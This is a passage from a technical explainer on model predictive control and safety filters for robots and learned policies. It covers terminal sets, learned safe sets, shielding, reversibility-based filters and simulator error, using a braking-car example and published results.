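$$F(f(x,\pi(x))) - F(x) \le -\ell(x,\pi(x))$$

Now take the patched-up plan from the feasibility proof and compare its cost with the cost $V$ of the old plan. The new plan saves the step already taken, $\ell(x_0,u_0)$. It adds one step at the end and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one:

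$$V - \ell(x_0,u_0) + \big[\ell(x_N,\pi(x_N)) + F(x_{N+1}) - F(x_N)\big] \le V - \ell(x_0,u_0)$$

The condition on $F$ makes the bracket at most zero, so the cost of the best plan falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. If step costs are zero only at the target and grow with the distance from it, the cost of the best plan cannot keep falling this way unless the system approaches the target. Adding up the steps also shows that the system's total cost over all future time is at most the $V$ of the first plan.

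This argument doesn't apply to the car that earns reward for speed, because its step costs are negative and it has no target at which to rest. Its safety comes from the terminal set alone, so the terminal cost can stay at zero.

### Doing without a terminal set

The car with a 5-second horizon was safe without any condition on the end of its plans. Grüne explains two ways to guarantee this in general, and both are hard to use. The designer can choose the permitted states $X$ so that they already form a safe set, but still has to find such a set. Alternatively, the designer can show that the set of states with a feasible plan stops shrinking once the horizon reaches some length. This happens at 4 seconds for the car, and at three steps for a system with two state variables that Boccia and colleagues work through. It is easy to check for the car because the braking distance follows from a formula,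 but nobody can verify it for most machines.

A third approach works for controllers that steer towards a resting point. It requires a number $\gamma$ that compares two costs from the same state: the cost of the best plan, whatever its length, must be at most $\gamma$ times the cheapest possible single step. If one $\gamma$ holds for every state and every plan length, a formula that Grüne gives reduces to

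$$N > 1 + \frac{\ln \gamma}{\ln \gamma - \ln(\gamma-1)}$$

and any horizon that satisfies it makes the system converge. For $\gamma = 2$, three steps are enough. For $\gamma = 10$ it takes 23 steps, and for $\gamma = 100$ it takes 460. Longer horizons also bring the total cost closer to the optimum. With $\gamma = 10$, a horizon of 29 steps guarantees that it is at most twice the optimum.

To use the formula, the designer has to know the cost of reaching the resting point from every state. Boccia and colleagues give an example where this cost has no upper limit. The state is a single number $x$ that must stay between −1 and 1, and an action $u$ from the same range changes it to $2x + u$. At $x = 1$ the only permitted action is −1, which keeps the system at 1 forever. At 0.999 the system can escape, but even the strongest action only doubles its distance from 1 at each step, so it needs about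 nine steps to get halfway to zero. At 0.999999 it needs about 19. No single $\gamma$ covers the whole range, so the formula gives no horizon for this system.

Their theorem for linear systems avoids the problem by leaving out the edge of the maximal safe set. It does not cover nonlinear robots, and Lunardi and colleagues object that the designer generally cannot know how long the horizon should be for such robots.

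*A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon, 2015) shows how to calculate a sufficient horizon for MPC without a terminal set or terminal cost, using a terminal set and terminal cost designed for ordinary MPC. The computer then has a simpler problem to solve at each step, but the designer still has to construct both.

### Mayne's defence of the terminal constraint

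Most process-control applications run without a terminal constraint, and critics cite this as an argument against using one. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, replies that these applications avoid all hard limits on the state. If a controller has hard limits, effects missing from the model can leave it with no plan that satisfies them, and it would then need a separate recovery mechanism. A designer who accepts this risk for other hard limits has no reason to leave out the terminal one. Mayne also cites his earlier proof that recursive feasibility with hard state limits requires a safe terminal set, either explicit or implicit. The set is implicit if the best plans end in it without being forced to, as long as the system starts from a suitable region.

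This is a good answer to the argument from industrial practice, since that record rests mostly on soft limits.

Mayne concedes that terminal sets are hard to compute. Designers often describe a terminal set as a flat-faced shape in the space of states, because this keeps the planning problem easy to solve for linear systems. He writes that nobody can reliably compute such shapes for large problems, and industrial problems can have hundreds of state variables and thousands of constraints. He also finds no fully satisfactory terminal conditions for systems with unbounded random disturbances. Boccia and colleagues add that a terminal constraint can reduce the range of states in which the controller operates, as it did for the car that had to plan for a standstill.

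A terminal set is useful if it is both large and safe, but for nonlinear machines, engineers can usually compute large safe sets only approximately.

### Learning a safe set

The car's terminal set can be read as a rule that the highest safe speed at distance $d$ is $\sqrt{10d}$. A robot arm needs a similar rule, but its safe speed depends on the angles of all its joints and the direction they are moving in. Reachability analysis could in principle compute this rule exactly, but the amount of computation grows too quickly with the number of joints to be practical.

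Andrea Del Prete's group at the University of Trento trains a neural network to predict the highest speed from which a robot arm can still come to rest without breaking a limit, given its posture and direction of motion. An optimiser finds this speed for many random postures and directions, and the network learns from these examples to predict it for postures it has not encountered. The controller accepts a state if the arm's speed is below the predicted maximum minus a safety margin of, say, 10%.

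The margin is meant to ensure that every accepted state is safe. Even then, the accepted states may not form a safe set in the strict sense. Suppose a network for the car reproduces $v^2 \le 10d$ correctly but wrongly rejects all speeds between 10 and 12 m/s. The car can still stop from every state the network accepts. But a car braking from 20 m/s has to pass through the rejected speeds, so it cannot stay in the accepted set. While the end of its one-second plan falls in the gap, the planning problem has no solution, although the car is in no danger. At 0.1 seconds per step, this lasts at most five steps.

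### Moving the constraint along the horizon

A controller can cross such a gap by recording that an earlier step of its plan was safe. If the state at step 7 of the current plan lies in the accepted set, then after one action the same state is 6 steps away. The controller can therefore require step 6 of the next plan to be in the set, and the next plan can meet this requirement if the simulator is exact.

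*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller built on this idea. A hard constraint requires the state to lie in the accepted set at one step of the plan, and that step moves one step closer to the present at every replanning. A soft constraint encourages the last state of the plan to lie in the set too. Whenever it does, the hard constraint moves back to the end of the horizon. The system may therefore leave the accepted set for a while, as long as it returns before the hard constraint reaches the present.

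The 2023 paper contained a proof that this controller is recursively feasible if the system can always return to the set within $N$ steps. In 2026 Lunardi and colleagues reported that the proof mistakenly treated the predicted safe state as fixed. The controller may choose a different safe state each time it replans, and the time needed to return to the set may differ between these states. The corrected theorem requires a single number $K$, no greater than $N$, such that from every state in the set, the system can be back in the set after $K$ steps.

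The correction matters a lot for the car with the gap in its set. The car can always return within five steps, so a one-second horizon of ten steps met the original condition. The corrected condition fails for every $K$ below 20, because some permitted starting speed always ends up between 10 and 12 m/s after $K$ steps of full braking. The car therefore needs a two-second horizon to meet it. The car might still avoid a crash with a one-second horizon, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

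*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses more computing power instead. It solves several planning problems in parallel, each requiring a different step of the plan to be in the set. In the version that Lunardi and colleagues analysed in 2026, the controller picks the solution that is in the set at the latest step. Recursive feasibility then requires only that, for some $r$ below $N$, a system that can reach the set in $r$ steps can also reach it at some later step within the horizon. The car with the gap meets this condition with a one-second horizon.

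All of these conditions are at least as hard to verify exactly as ordinary safety of the set, so the group adds an emergency stop. When the hard constraint is about to run out, the controller calculates a path to standstill from the last predicted state in the accepted set, follows the old plan to that state, and then stops the arm. This requires an exact simulator and enough time for the calculation. The set can have gaps, but the arm must be able to stop from every state in it.

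### How the learned sets performed

La Rocca, Lunardi and colleagues tested an early version on a simulated double pendulum in *Safe Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*. The 2023 paper used a simulated arm with three joints. In both, the target lay close to a joint limit, so a poorly designed controller would overshoot it. Each controller ran 100 times, starting from the same kind of random postures.

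| System and margin | Controller | Finished | Stopped safely | Broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, 5% | No terminal set | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| | Terminal set and emergency stop | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| | Receding constraint and emergency stop | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Three-joint arm, 2% | No terminal set | 69 | – | 31 |
| | Soft terminal set | 69 | – | 31 |
| | Hard terminal set and emergency stop | 70 | 8 | 22 |
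| | Receding constraint and emergency stop | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| Three-joint arm, 10% | No terminal set | 69 | – | 31 |
| | Soft terminal set | 69 | – | 31 |
| | Hard terminal set and emergency stop | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| | Receding constraint and emergency stop | 77 | 20 | 3 |

A soft terminal set without an emergency stop prevented no failures on the three-joint arm. This is evidence against the common practice of softening the constraint and hoping that the system returns to the set. Moving the constraint along the horizon reduced failures more than the emergency stop did and let the arm finish more tasks.

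In the 2023 result, the receding-constraint controller had one 5-millisecond step to calculate its emergency stop, but Lunardi and colleagues report that the calculation took up to 80 milliseconds. The simulation paused until the calculation finished, which a moving arm could not do. By 2026 the group had shortened the emergency path and limited the solver to one iteration. The calculation then took 1.7 milliseconds on average and stayed below 5 milliseconds in 99.76% of cases.

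In a harder task from the 2026 tests, a simulated Unitree Z1 arm, with four of its joints moving, had to reach targets close to a ball and the ground. Each controller ran 400 times. With a horizon of 15 steps, or 75 milliseconds, the controller without a terminal set failed in almost 70% of the runs. With 45 steps and a margin above 30%, the receding-constraint controller failed in fewer than 2%. These few failures mean its assumptions did not always hold.

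Lunardi and colleagues checked the assumptions on 100,000 states near the edge of the learned set. The solver could not confirm the ordinary condition for a safe set in 0.91% of them. The share was 0.69% for the corrected receding-constraint condition and 0.02% for the condition the parallel controller relies on. The theoretical case for solving the problems in parallel is therefore stronger, although both controllers did well in the simulations.

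These methods make the controller safer but don't speed up planning at a given horizon. In the 2026 tests, with the same horizon, 99% of planning rounds took at most 4.68 milliseconds without a terminal set and 4.78 milliseconds with the receding constraint. There was no timing for the parallel controller because the software solved its problems one after another. The methods save time by allowing a shorter horizon. On the double pendulum, La Rocca and colleagues gave the controller without a terminal set a horizon of 32 steps and the others 28, to offset the time needed for the others' extra constraints. The controllers with the shorter horizon still failed far less often.

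Much of the computation takes place before the controller runs. Producing 600,000 training examples for four moving joints took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine, and 1.2 million examples for five joints took about 72 hours. The network is valid only for the obstacles and joint limits used in training, so even changing a safety distance requires retraining.

The group also ran the receding-constraint controller on a real Z1 arm with all six joints moving. The arm followed a box held by a person who deliberately led it towards obstacles, and it broke no limit. This shows that the calculations are nearly fast enough for hardware. 99% of solver runs took at most 8.29 milliseconds, within the 10-millisecond time step, although the complete cycle took longer than a step 8% of the time. The test is weaker evidence for safe feedback control because, due to joint friction, the controller planned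 each step from its own previous prediction instead of the arm's measured state. The arm's built-in controller then followed the resulting path.

### Moving the target

A *feasibility governor* is a small program placed in front of an MPC controller that changes the target without changing the terminal set. It is used when the controller's plans have to end at or near a target. If no plan can reach the requested target within the horizon, the governor substitutes the reachable target closest to it, then moves the substitute toward the requested one as the system advances.

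Suppose the car has a one-second horizon and must park at a mark 200 m away, and every plan must end at rest on the target. No plan can reach the mark within one second. At 5 m/s, however, the car can stop within 2.5 m, so the governor sets a temporary target 2.5 m ahead and keeps moving it forward. The car arrives safely but takes at least 40 seconds, because it is still limited to 5 m/s. The designer also has to work out in advance which combinations of state and target have a plan. A governor therefore helps when the target is out of reach, but a car that must travel at 20 m/s still needs a larger terminal set or a longer horizon.

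## Can prediction make a learned policy safe?

A learned policy can pursue long-term reward but does not check its actions against the failure set. MPC does check them, but it plans only as far as its horizon. Engineers can combine the two by letting the policy pursue the task and using prediction only to check and correct its proposed actions, in a module called a *predictive safety filter*. If the filter finds a safe continuation after the proposed action, it passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a different one.

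The filter needs a simulator, the constraints and a terminal set, but not the reward. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) argues that keeping a system safe is therefore generally easier than controlling it well. The designer can retrain or replace the policy without redesigning the filter. The proposed actions could even come from a person, such as a student driver, whom the filter overrides when necessary.

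### Changing the action as little as possible

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter solves an MPC problem at every step, but with an unusual cost. Let $u_L$ be the action that the policy proposes:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \|u_L-u_0\|$$

The plan must satisfy the usual MPC constraints and end in a terminal set $S$. The optimizer minimizes only the distance between the plan's first action and the proposed one. The remaining actions form a backup plan, which only has to meet these requirements. If some permitted plan starts with $u_L$, the minimum distance is zero and the policy's action is applied unchanged.

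Suppose the car's policy learned to drive on empty roads and always proposes top speed. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from the obstacle, and acts every half second. The filter uses $v^2 \le 10d$ as its terminal set. If the car held its speed for the next half second, it would be 35 m from the obstacle and need 40 m to stop. The filter therefore brakes at about 2.4 m/s², the gentlest braking after which the car can still stop in time. If the policy had proposed braking at 3 m/s², the filter would have changed nothing.

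Sometimes no plan of full length exists. The filter then works through these steps:

1. Solve the problem with the full horizon $N$. If a plan exists, execute its first action.
2. If not, solve the problem with a horizon shortened by the number of steps since the last full-length plan. The unused part of that plan satisfies the shortened problem, so a solution always exists.
3. Once the horizon has shrunk to zero, the system is in $S$. A known terminal controller takes over until a full-length plan exists again.

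A full-length plan may not exist because Wabersich and Zeilinger place a weaker condition on $S$ than recursive feasibility requires. The terminal controller must keep the system within its constraints forever, but the system may leave $S$. The car's learned set with a gap between 10 and 12 m/s would meet this condition, since the car can brake safely from every state in it. If $S$ is a safe set in the strict sense, a full-length plan always exists and the filter never goes past its first step.

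All of this assumes an exact simulator, so the basic filter also requires every planned state and action to lie in a region where the model is known to be correct. That would stop a learning system from exploring anywhere new. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tested a second version that allows for model errors.

### A pendulum and a model racing car

In the test, a policy had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum with a weak motor from hanging (0°) to upright (180°). The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the pendulum could overshoot upright by at most 5°. The terminal set contained angles within 30° of hanging and speeds up to 30° per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. At every step, the filter searched for a 20-step plan that would bring the pendulum back to this set.

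The policy learned by trial and error in episodes of 70 steps, and the filter's model was refitted to the new data after each episode. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as its model improved, although the policy was also improving.

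In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) applied the method to real hardware, a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide. Their filter planned 60 steps ahead at 80 steps per second, or three-quarters of a second. The terminal set contained states close to driving along the centre line at a constant speed, so the car did not have to be able to stop within the horizon.

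In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick, then deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track. In the second, a neural network learned to imitate an MPC racing controller. During the first training episode, the filter repeatedly intervened to stop the network from cutting corners. A few episodes later, the network needed almost no major corrections. Tearle and colleagues note that the expert controller can label the training data offline, so the network can benefit from predictions over a horizon too long for real-time driving.

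The guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest. Tearle and colleagues used soft constraints for both the track limits and the terminal set so that a solution always exists, and they designed the terminal set for bends of constant curvature. They found no violation on such bends in a search from 1,000 random starting points, but the guarantee does not strictly hold where one bend changes into another. The experiments are good evidence that a filter can run fast enough to control a machine near its physical limits, but they do not prove that it always keeps the car on the track.

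### Checking a known manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan

In 2021, Osbert Bastani published a simpler method, *model predictive shielding*, which replaces the search for a plan with a single rollout. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as full braking. Before each action, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy and then a fixed number of steps of the backup policy. If this rollout avoids the failure set and ends in a state where the system can stay safely, the shield executes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

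The shield accepts an action only after checking that the backup policy works from the resulting state, so if the next proposal fails the test, the shield can still safely switch to the backup policy. Its corrections are cruder than the optimising filter's. In the example above, with the car 45 m from the obstacle, the shield applies full braking at 5 m/s², where the optimising filter would apply 2.4 m/s².

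In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare shielding with two other filters that rely on a backup policy. They prefer *gatekeeper*, which one of them, Dimitra Panagou, had helped develop.

The third method, the *backup control barrier function* or Backup CBF, uses the backup policy to measure a safety margin $h$. This is the smallest distance from failure that the system would reach if the backup policy took over now. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one for which

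$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$. So the margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. For the car, $h$ is the distance that would remain after full braking, $d - v^2/10$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter starts to brake at 60 m. The margin there is 20 m, so it may shrink by at most 20 m per second, which is exactly what happens if the car holds 20 m/s. With $\alpha = 2$ it starts at 50 m. Either way, the car brakes earlier than necessary, but more smoothly. The filter never executes the backup policy itself.

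Shielding checks whether the backup policy would work after one more step of the learned policy. Gatekeeper checks this for one step, two steps and so on up to a limit, and lets the learned policy continue if the backup would work after at least one of them. Shielding is therefore a special case of gatekeeper with only one switching time, so gatekeeper accepts every action that shielding accepts. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper leaves the action unchanged wherever Backup CBF does, except possibly at the edge of that region.

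The additional switching times matter because a backup policy can fail even when the learned policy is safe. In one simulation, a car drives along a clear lane on a five-lane road. Its backup policy is to move to an empty lane farther to the side, but another vehicle is in the lane between the car's lane and the empty one. As this vehicle closes off the way across, the shield predicts that the backup policy will no longer work one step later. It therefore switches to the backup policy immediately, and the car changes lanes even though driving straight on would have been safe. Gatekeeper also checks later switching times, predicts that the way will be clear again, and keeps the car in its lane.

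In a second simulation, a robot must go down a narrow hallway with a pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly moves through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to hide in the pocket. With shielding or Backup CBF, the robot retreats every time the obstacle approaches and never reaches its goal. Gatekeeper lets the obstacle pass once, then finds that the robot can get through.

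| Simulation | Filter | Steps with the policy's action unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| | Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.9 ms |
| | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.6 ms |
| | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.6 ms |

Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's average time in the hallway to 1.3 ms. The percentages are averages over only five runs in situations chosen to expose the weakness of the other two filters, so they are poor evidence of how often that weakness matters in practice. The theorem about shielding, however, holds in general.

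Gatekeeper intervenes less than shielding because it relies on longer predictions. Under shielding, the robot can always switch to its backup policy immediately. Gatekeeper may approve a stretch of the learned policy during which switching to the backup would fail, as long as the switch is predicted to work at the end. In the hallway, the check covers up to 10 seconds of the learned policy followed by 12 seconds of the backup policy. If the obstacle behaves unexpectedly before the backup is available again, the robot may have no tested way to avoid it.

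### Planning a better response

Gatekeeper improves the test but still runs the plain backup policy when the test fails. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues keep the test unchanged and improve what the robot does when it fails the test. They observe that a backup policy that stops the robot in front of an obstacle also keeps the robot from learning to drive around it.

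In their method, a failed test starts a planner, which looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(x_i,u_i) + \gamma^n Q(x_n,u_n).$$

The first term is the reward within the planning horizon of $n$ steps. In the second, $Q$ is the learned policy's own estimate of the reward after that. The backup policy must still work from every state on the path. If the planner finds no such path, the shield executes the backup policy as before. During training, the learned policy receives a penalty for each proposal that fails the test and also learns from the actions the planner chose instead.

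Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost through interventions shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, provided the planner can examine an unlimited number of samples. This reduction is small at short horizons. Their experiments use $n=5$, and with a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\gamma^5$ is 0.95. Most of the practical benefit must therefore come from the planner's ability to find a detour at all, and from the estimate $Q$.

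They tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which had moving obstacles. The hardest required an agent to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. Five of the results show how much the benefit varies:

| Task and type of agent | Interventions per episode: shielding | Interventions per episode: with planner | Final reward: shielding | Final reward: with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
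| Two thick rotating walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planner reduced interventions by 76%. With ordinary shielding, interventions often increased during training. The policy learned to head straight for the goal, and the backup policy pushed it back each time it ran into the first wall. Three methods without a shield only discouraged violations during training. They earned negative rewards in all eight tasks, and their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

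The planner helps most when there is a detour that the backup policy would not find. It does not solve the problem Kim and colleagues describe, because it still evaluates every state by whether the backup policy would work from there. It also needs a perfectly predictable environment, and it took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 8 m.

### When nobody has written down the failure set

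All of these filters need someone to specify which states count as failures. This is easy for a car that must not hit a wall, but harder for a robot that drives fast over rough ground. An engineer can simulate how the robot flips over but cannot easily list every combination of speed, slope and steering that makes it flip. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) proposes a filter that needs only the simulator, called SAVMPC (Safety Assessment Via Model-Predictive Control).

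Their filter accepts an action only if it can be undone. It simulates the proposed action from the current state $x$ to the next state $x'$. Then it uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples many action sequences and favours the cheaper ones, to look for a way from $x'$ back to $x$. The way back must come within a tolerance $\delta$ of $x$ in at most $T$ steps:

$$x_0 = x', \qquad \|x_k - x\| \le \delta \quad \text{for some } k \le T$$

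If MPPI finds none, the filter gets another action from the policy. After a set number of failures, it ends the run and resets the training environment.

The method assumes that a system can never leave an unsafe state. If $x$ is safe and the system can return to it from $x'$, then $x'$ must be safe. The filter checks for such a return at every step, which links each new state to a starting state known to be safe. If the returns are exact, the check also excludes irrecoverable states, because $x'$ is recoverable if the car can get back from it to a state in which it can still stop.

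Pflueger and Everett compared the filter's decisions with the true safety function in a simulated arena with fifteen obstacles. A random policy drove a robot through 300,000 trajectories of ten steps each, for up to three million checks. With the stricter tolerance of 0.075, the filter rejected 264,064 safe actions, at an average distance of 0.302 units from the nearest constraint. With a tolerance of 0.15, it rejected 27,974 safe actions, at an average distance of 0.081 units. No unsafe state passed in either test, so the stricter setting prevented no additional failures.

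The filter also performed about as well as a shield with direct access to the safety function when an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. The average final reward was 534 with SAVMPC and 538 with the true function, and no violations occurred with either. Without a shield, 77% of training episodes ended in a violation.

Reversibility is a poor substitute for safety when a harmless action cannot be undone. A drone's battery only drains during flight, so if charge is part of the state, the drone cannot return exactly to an earlier state while flying. A car at 20 m/s on an empty road could return to its previous position and speed only by stopping, backing up and accelerating forward again. That takes at least 16 seconds, even if the car can accelerate in both directions as hard as it brakes. A filter with a short horizon would therefore block ordinary driving. The robot in the arena test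 could return much more easily because it had no momentum to overcome.

The opposite error, accepting a harmful action because the machine can go back afterward, is more dangerous. A car can run a red light and then reverse. In the simple simulator from the car example, a car can also drive through the obstacle and return, so the filter would accept the collision. This could not happen in Pflueger and Everett's tests because the simulator ended the run whenever the robot hit something. That made the assumption that failure is permanent true by construction, but only because somebody had already defined what counts as a collision. The method saves the designer that work only where the simulated physics makes failure permanent, as when a robot falls on its back and cannot get up.

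The tolerance can also let unsafe actions pass. As the condition is written, the return path may have zero steps, so any action that changes the state by less than $\delta$ passes automatically. A car at 20 m/s moves 0.1 m in a 5-millisecond step, so with distances in metres and a tolerance of 0.15, the filter would accept every action all the way to the obstacle. Pflueger and Everett acknowledge that a looser tolerance is more likely to let unsafe states pass. The right value also depends on how far the system moves in one step.

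### Does filtering make a policy worse at its task?

A filter that overrides a policy during training changes what the policy learns. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not lower the performance the policy can reach, although researchers have often assumed that filtering does. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$. A *perfect* filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

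Their theorem treats the filter as part of the environment in which the policy learns. It states that the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the reward of the policy and filter together is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never risks failure.

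The last claim follows from comparing the choices available at each state. The actions that can come out of a perfect filter are exactly the safe ones. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action:

$$\max_{a}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\} = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}$$

Here $V(x')$ is the value of the next state. Since the two sides are equal at every state, the best achievable long-run rewards are also the same.

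The car example shows how little a policy may need to learn when a filter protects it. A policy that always commands top speed is optimal if the filter is perfect, because the filter lets the car drive at 20 m/s until the last possible moment and then brakes. Without the filter, the same policy would hit the obstacle at full speed. Oh and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay in place after training. Banerjee and colleagues' penalty for failed proposals counters this dependence by teaching the policy to avoid triggering the shield.

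Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks. In one task the robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. A second filter used a neural network to estimate safety instead of running a simulation. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two learning methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one, and the first filter did clearly better on the circle.

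These results are encouraging, but they test something slightly different from the theorem. The rollout filter is not known to be perfect, because it depends on a learned fallback policy that may be too cautious. The count of zero violations also covers only the task policy's training, which lasted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for two million simulated steps.

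Shielded agents did earn less reward in other experiments. In a navigation task that Pflueger and Everett used, an unfiltered agent averaged a reward of 959, compared with 782 for an agent whose shield had access to the true safety function and 843 for one with SAVMPC. The unfiltered agent broke a constraint in 4.6% of episodes, so part of its advantage may come from risks that no safe policy could take. Unlike a perfect filter, the shields ended the run with a 100-point penalty when repeated proposals failed, instead of supplying a safe action. The substitute action also affects reward, as Banerjee and colleagues' task with rotating walls shows. Ordinary shielding and the version with a planner apply the same test, but with two thick walls and free acceleration, only the version with a planner earned a high reward. Ordinary shielding's backup policy kept pushing the agent back from the first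 wall. The three methods without a shield earned even less than ordinary shielding there, so this task gives no evidence that filtering itself lowers reward.

The theorem does not cover these shields, because it requires a filter that permits every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It also requires the filter to always respond the same way to the same state and proposal, which a filter that falls back on a stored plan may not do. But the argument about available choices still applies to a stricter filter if its responses are consistent, so the policy can learn the best behaviour that filter permits. For example, if the car's filter always enforces $v^2 \le 8d$ instead of $v^2 \le 10d$, the best the policy can do is brake at 4 m/s² from 50 m, reaching the obstacle safely after 5 seconds instead of 4.5.

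## What happens when the simulator is wrong?

A simulator can be wrong in three ways. It may contain a wrong parameter, such as a braking limit of 5 m/s² for a car whose worn brakes can reach only 4 m/s². Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, may push the machine off the predicted path differently each time. Or the machine may enter a situation for which the simulator has no data, as when a network trained on dry roads has to predict braking on ice. More measurements can correct the parameter, fill the gap in the data, and show how strong gusts tend to be, but they don't make the next gust predictable.

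### The car with weak brakes

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s², but the simulator uses 5. The car approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s with a 5-second horizon. As before, it holds its speed until the obstacle is 40 m away and then brakes fully. Stopping really takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m, so the car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 40} = \sqrt{80} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s}.$$

Replanning can correct an error that shows up while the car still has room to respond, such as a misread distance or a gust of tailwind. The wrong braking limit stays hidden for longer because each prediction of the car's next state is correct while the car holds its speed. The first mismatch between prediction and measurement appears just after the car starts to brake, half a second after recovery became impossible. The planning problem then has no solution, and the car can only keep braking.

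If the vehicle brakes at 4.9 m/s², just 2% less than the simulator assumes, it collides at 2.8 m/s because the controller leaves no spare distance. One metre of clearance would prevent that collision, but if the vehicle braked at 4 m/s², the clearance would have to be ten metres.

A more cautious terminal set only partly corrects for a simulator that overestimates the brakes. The set $v^2 \le 8d$ contains exactly the states from which a car with 4 m/s² brakes can stop. With a one-second horizon, however, the plan still includes a second of braking at 5 m/s² before the car reaches that set. The car starts to brake at 45.6 m and hits the obstacle at 5.9 m/s. The designer has to allow for the error throughout the plan, including at its end.

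### How errors grow along a rollout

In a rollout, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so an error at one step carries over into all later ones. Let $f$ be the real system and $\hat f$ the simulator, and suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that $\hat f$ is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$: two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart after one simulated step with the same action. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the real state $x_k$ and the predicted state $\hat x_k$. Then

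$$e_{k+1} \le \|f(x_k,u_k)-\hat f(x_k,u_k)\| + \|\hat f(x_k,u_k)-\hat f(\hat x_k,u_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L e_k.$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $N$ times gives

$$e_N \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{N-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^N-1}{L-1} \quad \text{for } L \neq 1.$$

For a one-step error of 1 cm and ten steps per second, the bound takes these values:

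| $L$ | After 10 steps (1 s) | After 50 steps (5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

The bound describes the worst case, in which all errors are in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so with $L = 1$, fifty independent errors of about 1 cm typically add up to 7 cm instead of 50. A wrong parameter is worse because its errors are all in the same direction. For the car with weak brakes, the predicted position during full braking is off by half a metre after one second and by 8 m after four.

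A one-second horizon keeps the prediction accurate but misses irrecoverable states. A five-second horizon is long enough to detect them, but with $L = 1.1$ its last predictions could be off by more than 11 m. A terminal set lets the designer keep the horizon short, but that set also has to be calculated from a model. The set $v^2 \le 10d$ is based on the same wrong braking limit as the simulator.

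### Why the optimiser favours wrong predictions

An optimiser makes simulator errors more harmful because it selects the plan that looks best. Suppose a controller compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each plan has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the best score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 such plans, the gap grows to about 3.9 points. A more thorough search therefore increases the error in the chosen plan's score, even though the simulator is no worse.

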